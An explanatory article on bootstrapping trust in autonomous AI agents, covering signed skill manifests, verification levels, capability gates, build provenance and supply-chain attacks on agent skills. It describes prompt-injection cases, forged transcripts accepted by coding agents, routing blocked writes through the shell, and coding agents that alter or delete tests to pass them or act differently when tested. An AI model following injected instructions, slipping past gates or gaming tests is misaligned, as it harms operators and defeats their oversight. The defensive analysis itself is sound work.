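# How autonomous software agents get their first trust level: verification before deployment and elevation at runtime

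## Why an agent's first trust level is a problem

An autonomous software agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, with little or no step-by-step human direction. Such agents read databases, edit files, send messages and move money. An agent's trust level determines what it may do without asking, and someone has to set that level before the agent starts. The first level is the hardest to justify because a new agent has no record in the job.

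More and more software depends on how agents get their first trust level. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources on how agents get permission to act. It cites a count of 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026 for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside software. A growing share of those tools carry out actions.

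For example, an online shop might deploy a support agent that reads customers' orders, writes to customers and issues refunds of up to 100 euros. The shop is the operator, the party that configures and runs the agent.

The language model inside this refund agent produces only text. An ordinary program around the model, called the runtime or harness, loads the agent's instructions, receives the model's requests and executes or refuses them. Each request is a tool call, a structured message that names a tool and its arguments, such as the refund tool with an order number and an amount. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) formally defines an agent as a pair (Core, T), where Core is the model, treated as a probabilistic function, and T is a set of authorised tools. Core takes the transcript so far and returns some text and a set of tool calls. The runtime adds the results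 to the transcript and runs Core again. Since Core is probabilistic, the same transcript can lead to different calls. The wording of a customer's email can also change what the agent does next, because tool results enter the transcript.

Agents often load skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts for a particular kind of task. The shop might download one for handling returns. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) treats every skill as untrusted code until someone has verified it. The paper is a single-author preprint, and Metere's company makes the software that implements its design. In that design, each skill carries a manifest, a machine-readable statement of what the skill is, who vouches for it and which capabilities it needs. A capability is a named kind of effect, such as reading files under a given path, posting to an external channel or paying a given amount.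 Those three nearly cover the refund agent's job. A privilege is a capability that the operator has granted.

A digital signature ties the manifest to a person or organisation. The signer computes it from the file with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed that exact file. The operator decides which signers to trust and keeps a trust root, which is a list of signing keys accepted without further proof. Testing usually happens in continuous integration (CI), an automated pipeline that builds and tests software on every change. Metere would let such a pipeline assign trust grades on the operator's behalf.

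A wrong first trust level matters most when the runtime cannot repair the damage. Metere classes an effect as irreversible when the runtime cannot restore the earlier state on its own. By this definition, a sent email is irreversible, and so is a refund once the money has left the shop's account.

### Identity, behaviour and authority

"The shop trusts its agent" can mean that the shop knows which agent it is dealing with (identity), expects it to act properly (behaviour), or has given it permission to act (authority). Any one of these can go wrong while the other two are in order. An impostor can present the refund agent's password. The genuine agent can be tricked into refunding an order that nobody placed. It can also behave properly for a year while using a payment key on which the shop forgot to set the 100-euro limit.

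Signatures establish identity and origin. Metere points out that a signature on a manifest shows that some signer endorsed the package at some point, but not that the package does what its manifest declares. An operator who trusts a skill because it is signed makes the same mistake as a computer user who assumes that a signed program contains no malware. Grigor and colleagues make the same distinction for code signing in general, which binds a program to its publisher before the program runs but guarantees nothing about its output afterwards. Both claims follow from what a signature computes, so they don't need experimental support.

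Agents can make this mistake too. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) examines orchestrators, which are agents that hand parts of a job to other agents. In one run, a user asked for a review of an installed skill that contained prompt injections, text written to hijack a model that reads it. The orchestrator, GPT-5.6-Luna, heard from two subagents, one displayed as GPT-5.6-Sol, a model from the orchestrator's own family, and the other as Kimi-K3. One of the two had instructions to disregard the risk. The GPT-5.6-Sol label was accurate, but it didn't indicate which subagent had those instructions. The preprint classes the run as trust in displayed identity. A single run illustrates how the error happens but can't show how often it does.

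*SoK* ("systematization of knowledge", 2025), a survey of the mismatch between trust and authorization in agents, notes that computer security has long used authorization as a stand-in for trust. Once a program had logged in and received its permissions, administrators expected it to behave predictably. That worked tolerably for programs that did the same thing every day. With an agent, what it is allowed to do can differ from what it should do, and this can change from one message to the next. Permissions are also broad. Surapani and colleagues cite a standard permission to send email, which doesn't specify the recipient or the task. The same permission would let the refund agent reply to a customer or send the whole customer list to a stranger.

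The suggested remedy starts by having the model propose an action and the surrounding system decide whether to allow it. The authority for that decision must come from a person, and the action must stay within what that person delegated.

The shop can check an agent's identity and decide how much authority to give it, but it has to predict how the agent will behave. A trust level is a decision about authority based on that prediction, and the first one is hard to set because the prediction is hard to make.

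### The regress

An operator who raises an agent's trust level relies on some evidence and on a decider, which may be a person, a program or a written policy. The grant is sound only if the evidence is reliable and the decider is competent and honest. The bootstrap problem is that relying on them is already a grant of trust, which needs its own evidence and decider, and those must be trusted in turn.

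Suppose the shop wants to let the refund agent pay refunds without approval because the agent has passed a test suite. Somebody wrote the tests, and a CI pipeline ran them and signed the result. The shop accepts the signature because an administrator added the pipeline's key to the shop's trust root. The owner gave her the power to do that, and the shop accepts the owner's authority without further justification.

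A chain like this can continue forever, in which case the agent never starts. It can also be circular, as when the agent's own account of its work is used as evidence for giving it more trust. Or it can stop at something the operator accepts without proof. Only the third option lets the agent start on evidence that does not come from the agent itself. The operator still has to decide what to accept without proof and how small to keep that assumption.

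The shop cannot avoid this problem by starting the agent with no privileges, because an agent that cannot pay refunds never builds up the record of paying them well that would support a promotion. If a person approves each refund, a record does build up, but it covers the agent and the approver together, and the shop has placed its first trust in the approver.

Researchers on trusted hardware met the same regress well before language models. In *Turtles All The Way Down*, McCune, Perrig and colleagues consider a user who wants to know whether her laptop carries malware. She could check it with her phone, but she has no better reason to trust the phone. They propose ending the regress with the iTurtle, a small device with a red and a green light that she would plug into her other machines and take as "axiomatically trustworthy". The manufacturer or a third party would have to certify the device,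 and McCune and colleagues concede that they have no satisfactory answer to why she should believe the certifier.

They also found a problem that applies to agents. A checker compares a machine's current state with a known-good state, which must first be established. Either a trusted third party supplies it, or the user assumes that the machine is clean on the first inspection and compares every later state with that one. An operator of agents has a similar choice between relying on someone who vouches for the agent and treating its early conduct as the standard. The second option fails if the early conduct was already bad.

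### What secure boot solved

A narrower version of this problem has a working solution. When a computer powers on, a small program in permanent memory starts a larger one, which starts a still larger one, until the operating system is running. On ordinary personal computers in the 1990s, each program started the next without checking it. *A Secure and Reliable Bootstrap Architecture* (Arbaugh, Farber and Smith, 1996) describes AEGIS, a system that adds this check. Before one program starts the next, it computes the next program's cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any byte changes, and compares it with a stored signed value. The next program runs if the two match; otherwise, AEGIS fetches a verified copy from a trusted source.

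Write Lᵢ for layer i, Iᵢ for the statement that this layer is intact, and Vᵢ for the check that it performs on the layer above. In its ideal form the chain is then:

I₀ = True

Iᵢ₊₁ = Iᵢ ∧ Vᵢ(Lᵢ₊₁)

The sign ∧ means "and". A layer counts as intact only if the layer below it is intact and the check succeeds, so the soundness of the whole machine depends on the first line. AEGIS assumes the first line without checking it, which means assuming that nobody has tampered with the motherboard, the processor or a small section of code in permanent memory. Using benchmarks from a 90 MHz processor, Arbaugh and colleagues estimated that the checks add only about 0.17 seconds to start-up.

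Many proposals for bootstrapping trust in agents draw on this model, but it transfers only in part. In *Bootstrapping Trust in Modern Computers*, a book on this line of research, Parno, McCune and Perrig (2010) describe what such a chain establishes as code identity. This consists of the program, its libraries, its configuration files and its initial inputs, usually condensed into one hash. Code identity gives guarantees at the moment of loading. For the time after that, they list two further approaches, rewriting the program in advance so that it obeys a policy or running an enforcement layer that watches it.

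Checks made when the refund agent loads leave much of its later behaviour unverified. The shop can hash the skill, the instructions and the configuration, but customers' messages arrive after those checks. An agent that pays a proper refund on Monday can be tricked by a well-written email into paying a fraudster on Tuesday, with every hash unchanged. Secure boot also relies on comparing what is loaded with a correct value known in advance, and nobody has such a value for "handles refunds sensibly".

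Who owns the machine also matters, because many agents run on someone else's infrastructure. Grigor and colleagues observe that secure boot and similar mechanisms assume an honest platform, and that a malicious host can still substitute the program, tamper with its inputs or forge its outputs. A shop that rents its agent from a provider therefore trusts that provider without proof, whether or not this is documented.

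### The credential paradox

The same problem arises on a smaller scale whenever an agent needs a credential, the key or token that a service accepts as proof of who is calling. The payment service will not process the refund agent's requests without one. But a careful issuer will not give the agent a credential until it has proved its identity, which itself requires a credential. Surapani and colleagues call this the bootstrap paradox.

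A crude solution is to install a powerful credential in advance. The agent then permanently holds broad privileges, including for tasks that never come up, and anyone who steals or misdirects the agent gets them all. Surapani and colleagues instead propose giving the running program a first identity that carries no right to act, and issuing authority for actions separately. This limits what the starting credential can do, but the design still relies on something unproved, because the infrastructure that launches the program has to vouch for it. They list establishing the first identity outside controlled infrastructure, where no such platform is available to vouch for the program, as an open problem.

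### Three answers

Proposals for agents differ over what to accept without proof and when others may rely on it. Some fix trust before the agent starts. Metere would record one of four grades in each skill's signed manifest and forbid any increase during a session, arguing that an increase at runtime "would re-introduce the trust-bootstrap problem". Others let trust rise or fall during operation. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, suggests promoting a skill after repeated reliable use and demoting it after one violation. *Trust-Gated Capability Control* (2026) proposes recalculating a trust score at every step and granting a capability only while the score is high enough. Surapani and colleagues would authorise each action separately when the agent calls a tool. The refund agent's right to pay 40 euros to a particular customer would then depend on that customer, that order and what the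 shop delegated, and much less on a general judgement of the agent.

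## Fixing trust before the agent starts

Metere argues in detail for settling trust in advance. A signature is no evidence of how a skill behaves, so somebody has to check what the skill does and finish before the agent reads its first customer email. The result then stays fixed until the session ends.

Most agents in use start from the opposite default. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared coding agents with operating systems and found that whatever the model outputs runs with the full authority of the user who started the agent, even when the model is following a downloaded skill. Some frameworks check where a skill came from, but according to *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (2026), they use this to grant access rather than deny it. NVIDIA's *A Trust Pipeline for Agent Skills* is closer to Metere's view. It treats a skill as a set of claims about itself, which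 a reviewer should be able to replace with evidence.

Metere wants to protect the operator against three dangers. A stranger may publish a malicious skill in a public registry. An outsider may hide instructions in a document that a harmless skill tells the agent to read. The agent itself, through error or manipulation, may write a bad skill, register it and use it. Metere assumes that nobody has stolen the operator's signing key or tampered with the runtime or the stored audit log.

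### What the manifest records

Metere writes a skill as (M, content, σ). M is the manifest, content is the instruction file together with the scripts it refers to, and σ is a signature over both. Changing one line of a script therefore invalidates the signature. The manifest has five mandatory fields:

- The label states how confidential the skill is. It consists of a rank, a set of compartments and any conditions on release. The shop might give its returns skill the rank "internal" and the compartment "customer data".
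- The capability list names every kind of effect that the skill intends to cause, drawn from a fixed vocabulary of at least nine kinds. For the returns skill, it would cover reading order files, writing to customers and paying up to 100 euros.
- The signer field identifies a key in the trust root.
- The version is a number that only rises. Once the runtime has seen a newer manifest for a skill, it rejects older ones, which stops an attacker from reinstalling a release with a known flaw.
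- The verification level records how much checking the skill has passed.

There are four verification levels. UNVERIFIED is the default and carries no claim about the skill's behaviour. At DECLARED, a signer from the trust root has examined the skill and attests that its effects stay within the capability list. Metere acknowledges that this attestation rests on the signer's professional reputation. At TESTED, the skill has also passed a trial in which hostile agents attempt destructive actions and the audit log must match what happened to the files. FORMAL requires a machine-checkable proof that the skill's behaviour stays within its capability list. This level was only an aspiration when the schema appeared on 18 May 2026. Eight days later, *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) described a way to reach it.

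### Loading a skill

The runtime takes each skill through seven steps before it reads any outside input:

1. It parses the manifest and rejects unknown fields, missing mandatory fields and keys crafted to corrupt the program that reads them.
2. It looks up the signer in the trust root and rejects the skill if the signer is not there.
3. It checks the signature against that signer's public key.
4. It confirms that the skill's label does not exceed the clearance for which the signer may sign.
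5. It confirms that the label does not exceed the operator's own clearance.
6. It confirms that the signer has the authority to attest the level that the manifest claims. If the manifest claims no level, the skill counts as UNVERIFIED.
7. It registers the declared capabilities, tagged with the verification level, with the part of the runtime that will later judge tool calls.

If any step fails, the runtime abandons the load and records why. After loading, it freezes the set of skills for the session.

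Two of these steps don't quite fit the rest of the schema. Step 2 requires even an UNVERIFIED skill to have a signer whom the operator already accepts. A skill from a stranger's registry therefore can't load until such a signer signs it, although the level's name suggests that it would load under close supervision. Step 6 depends on a limit to the verification level that each signer may attest, but the trust root has no field for this limit. Metere defines each entry in the trust root as a key identifier, a public key and a maximum clearance. Clearance concerns confidentiality, so a signer with a high clearance may still not be competent to attest that a skill passed its tests. An implementer would have to add the limit as a fourth value.

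The operator's signers are added to the trust root during start-up, and the runtime then locks the list before it reads any skill, model output or network traffic. Any later attempt to add or remove a signer produces an error, and the operator cannot override the lock. *enclawed* (Metere, 2026), which describes Metere's reference implementation, reports that the lock fixed a bug from development that let code running after start-up replace the trusted signers with an attacker's.

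Metere sums up the rules on trust levels in two of his twelve proposed guidelines for any runtime that loads skills. G11 makes every skill UNVERIFIED unless the operator, or a pipeline the operator authorised, has set a higher level at start-up. A valid signature and a passed clearance check are not enough to raise the level. G12 requires the runtime to have all levels in place before it reads outside input and forbids it to raise any level during the session. G12 also forbids the agent to alter a loaded skill.

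Suppose a customer's email leads the refund agent to edit its returns skill so that the skill no longer checks order numbers. Under G12, the runtime intercepts the edit, treats it as an irreversible action and asks the operator to approve it. Whatever the operator decides, the runtime logs the hash of the skill's content before and after the proposed change. An approved edit creates a new skill, which needs its own verification before the next session. Without this rule, the agent could rewrite a verified skill after loading it, and the trust level in the manifest would describe text that no longer existed.

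### What each level lets through

The capability gate is the part of the runtime that decides what happens to each tool call, based on the verification level of the skill in use and whether the runtime can undo the action. A file change counts as reversible if it goes through a buffer from which the runtime can restore the earlier state, and as irreversible otherwise. The runtime can therefore classify a call by the route it takes, without analysing the file system.

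Reversible calls go ahead at every trust level. An irreversible call begins with a logged request. A component called the broker approves or denies the request, the runtime carries out the call if it is approved, and the log records the outcome. The operator chooses the broker in advance. It may deny everything, apply a written policy that the model cannot reach, consult a remote service or refer the request to a person. If nobody answers in time, the broker denies the request by default.

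For an UNVERIFIED skill, every irreversible call goes through this approval process. From DECLARED upwards, the broker automatically approves irreversible calls listed in the manifest. TESTED adds a check between rounds of work, which ends the session if the log and the observed changes disagree. FORMAL works like TESTED at runtime.

Metere gives conflicting accounts of what happens to calls that the manifest does not list. The gate denies them outright in his account of the threats and his description of the capability vocabulary, but they go to the broker and may reach a person in his definition of the levels and his gate policy.

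In an invented example, the shop's refund agent sends 200 emails and pays 40 refunds of up to 100 euros on an ordinary day. All 240 actions are irreversible and on the manifest's list. The agent also attempts five irreversible actions that are not on the list: three refunds above 100 euros and two messages to the warehouse's chat channel. Its reads and buffered edits need no approval. The broker asks a person whenever it does not approve automatically.

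| Level | The 240 declared actions | Approvals a day if undeclared actions go to a person | Approvals a day if the gate denies them |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNVERIFIED | A person decides each one | 245 | 240 |
| DECLARED | Go ahead and enter the log | 5 | 0 |
| TESTED | Go ahead, with a check that can end the session | 5 | 0 |
| FORMAL | Same as TESTED | 5 | 0 |

Someone who spent 30 seconds on each of 245 approvals would need about two hours a day. Metere expects people under that load to approve without reading, and this is his main practical argument for verification.

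Reaching DECLARED, which takes one trusted signer's reading of the skill, removes all 240 approvals, and the tests and the proof remove none. They give the shop better grounds for letting the agent act alone, but a shop that mainly wants fewer interruptions has no reason to add them. This is awkward for a design that starts from the premise that a signature is not evidence of behaviour. A DECLARED skill differs from a merely signed one in that the signer claims to have examined it, and the runtime cannot confirm how carefully. The same problem appears in Metere's work on FORMAL, where a skill whose proof fails when the runtime rechecks it drops to DECLARED and still needs no approval for anything on its list.

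If the gate denies undeclared actions instead of asking a person to approve them, an attacker cannot get a tired employee to approve something the skill never claimed to need. But a customer owed 130 euros then has to wait for someone to pay the refund by other means. Skill authors who expect such refusals will be tempted to declare more than they need, perhaps payments of up to 1,000 euros. Metere regards this excess as harmless because the operator can see it by comparing the list with what the skill did. That is hard to accept because, under his own gate policy, everything on the list goes ahead without a person's approval from DECLARED upwards. With an excessive list, a hijacked agent can lose more money before anyone makes the comparison.

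Metere's later paper specifies denial for FORMAL only. Its dispatcher, the code that every tool call must pass through, rejects any call outside the manifest. *SkillGuard* (2026) combines a similar manifest with permission control and questions to the user at runtime. The permissions it governs include changes to the agent's own permission policy, whereas Metere rules out any rise in a skill's level during a session.

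### Why fixed levels, and why frozen ones

Metere prefers four named levels to a continuous trust score because a score would let the agent "argue itself into permission gradients". With named levels, somebody also has to decide which level the agent gets, and an auditor can examine that decision and an operator can withdraw it in one step. An agent whose score drifts from 0.71 to 0.74 could gain a payment right without anyone clearly deciding to grant it.

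The point about auditing is sound, but the number of levels on the scale has little to do with whether an agent can argue its way up. An agent can influence a score only if the score responds to what the agent does or writes. A score that a CI pipeline computed overnight would be as safe from persuasion as Metere's levels, because it would be frozen before the agent could affect it. Even a four-level scale would be open to persuasion if the agent could move up it while running.

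Metere's stated reason for the freeze is that raising a level at runtime would bring back the trust-bootstrap problem. The order of the loading steps suggests a fuller argument. Before the session starts, the operator's evidence comes from reviewers and tests, and no customer could have influenced it. During the session, the transcript contains text from strangers. If the agent's conduct then counts as evidence for promoting it, an attacker who can steer the conduct can influence the evidence. If the model also assesses that evidence, the attacker may be able to influence the assessment too. The shop would then need an independent reason to trust both the evidence and the assessment, which a verified starting level was supposed to make unnecessary.

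This argument works well against self-promotion but less well against a person who brings evidence from outside the session. Suppose the shop's reviewer finishes examining the returns skill at eleven in the morning, while the agent is already running with that skill at UNVERIFIED. She is as competent as she was at eight, and her evidence does not come from the agent, so raising the level on her word would not be circular.

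There is still a case for making the operator wait for a restart before raising the agent's trust level. The agent may have read a malicious email at ten, when a person was checking every payment. If its level rises at eleven, the email is still in the transcript, but the person no longer checks every payment. Restarting with an empty transcript removes the email before the agent gets more freedom. Reloading the old transcript after the restart may carry the attack into the new session. Li and colleagues found that three widely used coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, accept a forged transcript record as a message from the user when they resume an earlier session.

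The freeze also simplifies the software. A runtime with no function for raising a level gives an attacker no such function to call.

### The price of a frozen session

A frozen session cannot load a new skill. If the shop changes its returns policy at noon and has a new skill ready, it must restart the runtime and repeat the loading steps. An agent that writes its own skill can use it only in a later session, after someone has verified it. Metere accepts this restriction deliberately, because self-written skills are one of his three dangers. It is a small inconvenience for a shop that can restart its agent each night, but a considerable one when an agent is in the middle of a week-long task.

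Withdrawing trust is harder. Suppose the shop learns that a thief has had the key used to sign the returns skill since last month. Metere thinks the runtime should evict such a skill the next time the agent attempts an action, rather than let it finish its work. He lists this as an open problem, writing that existing methods for announcing revoked keys would carry over but that removing a skill mid-session needs more work. His own lock adds to the difficulty because it blocks removing signers as well as adding them, and it has no override. Until someone solves this, the shop's safest response is to stop the agent. A rule against raising trust could still allow lowering it, which an operator would want to do quickly.

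The freeze is also incomplete, because the signature protects only the instructions and the scripts they refer to. A script may call libraries that someone else maintains, and a change in one of those can alter what the skill does without changing the skill's own text. *Versioned Transitive Dependency-Closure Binding and Operation-Time Effect Governance for Agent Skills* (2026) addresses this gap with a system called ClosureBound, which checks after loading whether the code now in use, including everything it depends on, is the code that originally received permission.

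The gate also works only if every action passes through it. Metere assumes that the runtime can intercept each tool call before it takes effect, and considers this a weak assumption that any runtime for such skills can meet. In the coding agents that Li and colleagues tested, individual tools had their own access checks, so a file write that the file tool blocked could go through the command shell instead. Metere's vocabulary includes a capability for starting other programs, which a gate could control, but a skill allowed to start any program can bypass most of the other limits on its list.

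The buffer that makes actions reversible also has a limit. In Metere's implementation, it can take up to half of the computer's memory by default. When it is full, the runtime makes the oldest changes permanent to free space. If an agent makes enough changes, its early ones can therefore become permanent before anyone reviews them, even though the gate allowed them because the runtime could undo them.

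An environment variable selects one of the implementation's two versions at start-up. The default version, called "open", warns about missing or invalid signatures and allows changes to the trust root after start-up. Only the "enclaved" version requires valid signatures and applies the lock. Choosing the version this way is hard to reconcile with another of the twelve guidelines, which forbids any environment variable that disables the lock. The enclaved version also offers fewer functions. Of the extensions that come with the software, 28 have signed manifests, while Metere has deliberately left 96 unsigned, mostly connections to cloud services, so that the enclaved version refuses them. He reports that all 356 of the project's tests pass. The tests cover cases such as forged signatures and attempts to replace the trust root, so they support the claim that the mechanisms work as he intended,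 but they don't measure whether operators who use the mechanisms suffer fewer bad actions.

### A package that carries no authority

In Metere's schema, once an accepted signer has attested the list of what a skill needs, the skill may do everything on that list without asking. Fenoglio, Gjoreski and colleagues (2026), in *WebAgents*, keep needs and permissions separate. Their signed package contains a workflow, written instructions, data formats and a statement of the tools and other resources that the work requires. It contains no scripts or other executable code, and it does not grant itself any authority. Like Metere, Fenoglio and colleagues do not treat a valid signature as proof of safety. The person who runs the package decides separately which keys to accept and for what purpose.

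That person also grants or refuses each permission, chooses the model and approves specific tools. If the refund agent came as such a package, it could declare a need for a way to pay refunds. The shop would meet that need with its own payment tool and its own limit, and the package could not switch to a different address or read the payment key.

The runtime records these choices in a Run Plan, which uses hashes to fix the exact package, permissions, model and tools. Just before execution, it checks everything again and refuses to start if anything has changed. Fenoglio and colleagues therefore also fix trust before the agent starts, but only for a single run. A new tool or package requires a new plan and fresh authorisation. The researchers timed the automated checks on three packages, and the median was less than half a second for each, excluding the time a person spends deciding what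 to allow.

The researchers also tested whether the runtime enforces these rules, using 716 violations, such as altered packages, expired consent and calls to unapproved tools, and 295 matching cases without a violation. The runtime blocked every violation and accepted every harmless case. Without the check just before execution, it caught only 30.9 percent of the 55 violations in which a plan was altered after approval. This is good evidence that a single inspection at loading time is not enough. The trials used simulated models and services and a runtime that nobody had compromised. The 716 violations came from 61 templates that the researchers wrote themselves, so the perfect score applies only to those cases, not to attacks in general.

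WebAgents has no equivalent of Metere's verification levels. Users must decide on the same permissions for a package with a long record of testing as for a new one from an accepted signer. Fenoglio and colleagues suggest that outside evaluators could attest to a package's tested properties, and that each runtime could determine which evaluators to accept. They also leave confirmation of individual consequential actions to future work. They acknowledge that a malicious instruction can still lead an agent to misuse a capability that the user has approved. If the shop approves a payment tool with a limit of 100 euros, a deceptive email can cost it 100 euros, and cancelling the run will not recover the money.

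## What signatures, build records, tests and proofs each show

Freezing an agent's trust level before the session protects it from the agent, but the level can still be wrong if the evidence behind it is weak. An operator can collect four kinds of evidence in advance, from weakest to strongest: a signature on the files, a signed record of the build process, automated test results, and a mathematical proof about what the software can do.

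### Signatures

To sign the returns skill, its author runs a program that computes a hash of the files and combines it with the author's private key to produce the signature. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash, or to produce a valid signature without the private key. A successful check therefore shows that someone who had the key signed exactly these files. If an attacker raises the skill's refund limit from 100 euros to 1,000, the check fails unless the attacker has stolen the key and signed the altered version.

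Some designs put more into the signed statement. *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an agent carry a signed credential for each of its skills and tools. Anyone dealing with the agent would check who issued the credential, whether it belongs to this agent, whether its permissions fall within the agent's fixed limit and whether it is still current. These checks would stop an impostor from advertising a skill it doesn't have, but they would not stop a harmful skill with a properly issued credential. The proposal has not yet been tested in experiments.

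Many public skills lack even a signature. The marketplace for OpenClaw, a widely used open-source agent framework, requires no signing, review or declaration of capabilities, according to *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026). The paper also cites other researchers' counts of vulnerable and malicious skills. A scan of 42,447 skills from several registries found at least one vulnerability in 26.1 percent of them. Another scan, of 98,380 skills, confirmed 157 as malicious, or about 0.16 percent. In early 2026, the firm Koi Security found 341 malicious skills among the 2,857 then on OpenClaw's marketplace, almost 12 percent. A single campaign, ClawHavoc, had published 335 of them to install a password-stealing program.

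The 26.1 percent figure is not comparable with the other two because it counts vulnerable skills, which have a flaw that someone could exploit, rather than malicious skills, whose authors intend harm. It is also uncertain, since about 13 of every 100 findings by that study's scanner were false alarms. The two rates for malicious skills differ by a factor of about 75. One attacker can publish hundreds of packages in one place within days, so neither rate gives the shop reliable odds for the next skill it downloads. A trust root would have kept the ClawHavoc skills out of the shop's runtime, since the attackers' keys would not have been on the list. It would also have kept out skills from honest authors whom the shop had not yet accepted.

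### Build records

Reviewers usually read source code, but operators install a package built from it, and the package can differ from the source. Provenance is a signed record of the source, the build process and the platform used to make the package. The shop can use it to confirm that the returns skill it downloaded came from the repository its reviewer read.

Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is an industry framework that grades such records. SLSA's *Build* track has four levels:

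| Level | Requirement | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | Nothing |
| L1 | Provenance exists, possibly without a signature | Mistakes, though anyone can easily forge the record |
| L2 | A hosted build platform generates and signs the provenance | Tampering after the build |
| L3 | The platform also isolates builds from one another and keeps signing secrets away from the project's own build steps | Tampering during the build |

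The rule about signing secrets is needed because build steps often run code written by strangers. A build step is a command that the project chooses, such as installing a library or running the tests. If code in a build step could read the signing key, it could sign a record attributing any package to any source, and readers could trust the record only if they already trusted the code it described. At L3, malicious code in a build step may still alter the package, but it shouldn't be able to falsify the record of which repository and process produced it.

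Two attacks in 2026 got malicious packages published with valid provenance. On 11 May, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a popular set of JavaScript libraries, as CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack* reports. SLSA (2026) explains how they did it. The attackers proposed a change from a copy of the project and got malicious code to run inside the trusted repository. That code planted altered files in a cache of downloaded packages that separate builds share, and TanStack's genuine release process later loaded those files. The planted code then searched the build machine's memory for the short-lived token that the release process uses to identify itself, and used it to publish directly to npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. The provenance named the correct repository, workflow and version reference.

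Kurmi (2026), whose company StepSecurity detected the attack, reports that the packages carried valid provenance at Build L3. Yet L3 requires that builds not influence each other, even within the same project, and here one run passed malicious code to another through the shared cache. A valid L3 record is therefore weaker evidence than the definition of L3 suggests, because it doesn't establish that the pipeline was isolated in practice.

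In the other attack, on 1 June, the build process worked as intended, but the source code was malicious. According to Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research group, an attacker took over a Red Hat employee's GitHub account and pushed commits that bypassed code review. The attacker then triggered Red Hat's build process, which produced malicious versions of at least 32 packages with accurate provenance.

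A buyer who accepted only builds from a reviewed branch might have rejected the Red Hat packages, if the provenance recorded the branch. The same rule would not have helped with TanStack, where the recorded reference was correct. SLSA's Build track doesn't cover how a project reviews its source, but version 1.2 added a separate Source track that does. Even perfect records of the build and the source review would not show how the skill behaves, because, as Metere notes, a malicious skill can have provenance as good as a harmless one's.

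### Tests that compare the log with the world

Tests can examine how a skill behaves when an agent runs it. Metere bases his tests on a "biconditional", the condition that the agent's environment should change if and only if the audit log contains an approved and completed action that explains the change.

The tester chooses a finite set of things that the agent can alter, such as a folder of files, and compares its state before the run (s₀) with its state afterwards (s₁):

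D = the changes between s₀ and s₁

S = the irreversible actions that the log records as successfully executed

Each entry in D and S counts only as an operation and a target, such as "refund, Anna". The order doesn't matter, but the number of repetitions does. The run passes if the two collections are equal. Applied to the refund agent, the rule gives these results:

| What happens | Log (S) | Observed (D) | Result |
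|---|---|---|---|
| Anna's approved refund goes through | Anna | Anna | Pass |
| A refund bypasses the gate | None | Anna | Fail |
| Someone forges a log entry for a refund | Anna | None | Fail |
| An approved refund fails, but the log records success | Anna | None | Fail |
| Anna's approved refund goes to Ben | Anna | Ben | Fail |
| Anna's approved refund of 40 euros pays out 90 | Anna | Anna | Pass |
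| Anna's refund goes to Ben and Ben's to Anna | Anna, Ben | Ben, Anna | Pass |

Metere says a pass rules out the faults in the four failing rows. He acknowledges the gap over amounts, which is serious for a shop whose main safeguard is a limit on amounts. The swapped refunds reveal another gap. They contradict his claim that a pass rules out actions on the wrong target, because two misdirected refunds that cancel out will pass, although a single one will fail. The definition of S also doesn't check that an approval came before the execution. A payment that bypassed the gate and wrote its own execution record would pass.

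The comparison can't detect an agent that reads the customer list and leaks it through a channel the log doesn't cover, because reading a file doesn't change it. If someone else alters the files during the run, D will include their changes too. The method also works better for files than for emails or payments such as refunds. A tester can inspect a folder before and after the run, but the shop needs independent records from its mail provider and bank to check what the agent sent or paid.

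Metere tested the comparison in 27,000 simulated runs. A driver program created 10, 50 or 200 files and had 2, 4 or 8 agents work on them for 5, 10 or 25 rounds. It ran each of the 27 combinations in five versions, 200 times per version. One version was clean, and in each of the other four the driver injected one fault halfway through, for example by changing a file without going through the gate. The comparison accepted all 5,400 clean runs and rejected all 21,600 faulty ones.

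The broker in these runs approved every irreversible request, and the agents' roles pushed them to delete and overwrite files. A clean run could destroy much of the folder and still pass, because the log recorded the destruction correctly. The driver also injected exactly the faults that the comparison looks for, and comparing two collections gives the same answer whatever their size. The sweep is good evidence that the checking code works, but it is no evidence that a skill is safe, because it didn't test any particular skill.

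The same weakness affects the TESTED level, which a skill earns by passing this comparison in every round. Suppose the returns skill tells the agent to email the customer list to a stranger. If the manifest declares the email capability and the log records the email, the skill passes.

In another experiment, models from ten families wrote 9,724 payloads for Discord and Telegram. Of these, 4,816 were meant to be adversarial and the rest legitimate. An unprotected runtime blocked no payloads. Metere's open-source runtime, which combines the biconditional with an audit log and a scanner for leaking data, caught 76.3 percent of the adversarial payloads and flagged none of the legitimate ones. With a behavioural monitor added, it caught 80.2 percent of the adversarial payloads and wrongly flagged 0.6 percent of the legitimate ones.

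Metere attributes the misses to the attacking models. Some refused to write an attack, and others produced malformed or harmless requests, but all of these counted as adversarial. He reports that the runtime caught every payload that contained one of the four faults. This explanation doesn't fit easily with the monitor's results, because the monitor caught about 190 more adversarial payloads, which by his account contained none of the faults. Either the monitor flagged harmless requests, or some of the payloads were harmful in ways that the four faults don't cover. In both cases, the experiment measures how well a runtime filters messages and provides little evidence about the skills it loads.

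A test result also loses its value if the agent can change the test. Hua (2026), in *Beyond the Agent Harness*, cites evidence that coding agents modify or delete tests to pass them. The operator can prevent this by running the checks and signing the results where the agent can't reach them, which is similar to SLSA's rule on signing secrets. Hua's pipeline, which he alone operates for six projects, does this only partly, because the checks share a virtual machine and a system account with the program that publishes the software. He also found that one self-test gave a different result when the sandbox changed. A team that tests its agent on a developer's laptop therefore has weaker evidence about how the agent will behave on its server, and some models also behave differently when they detect a test.

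### Proofs about what a skill can do

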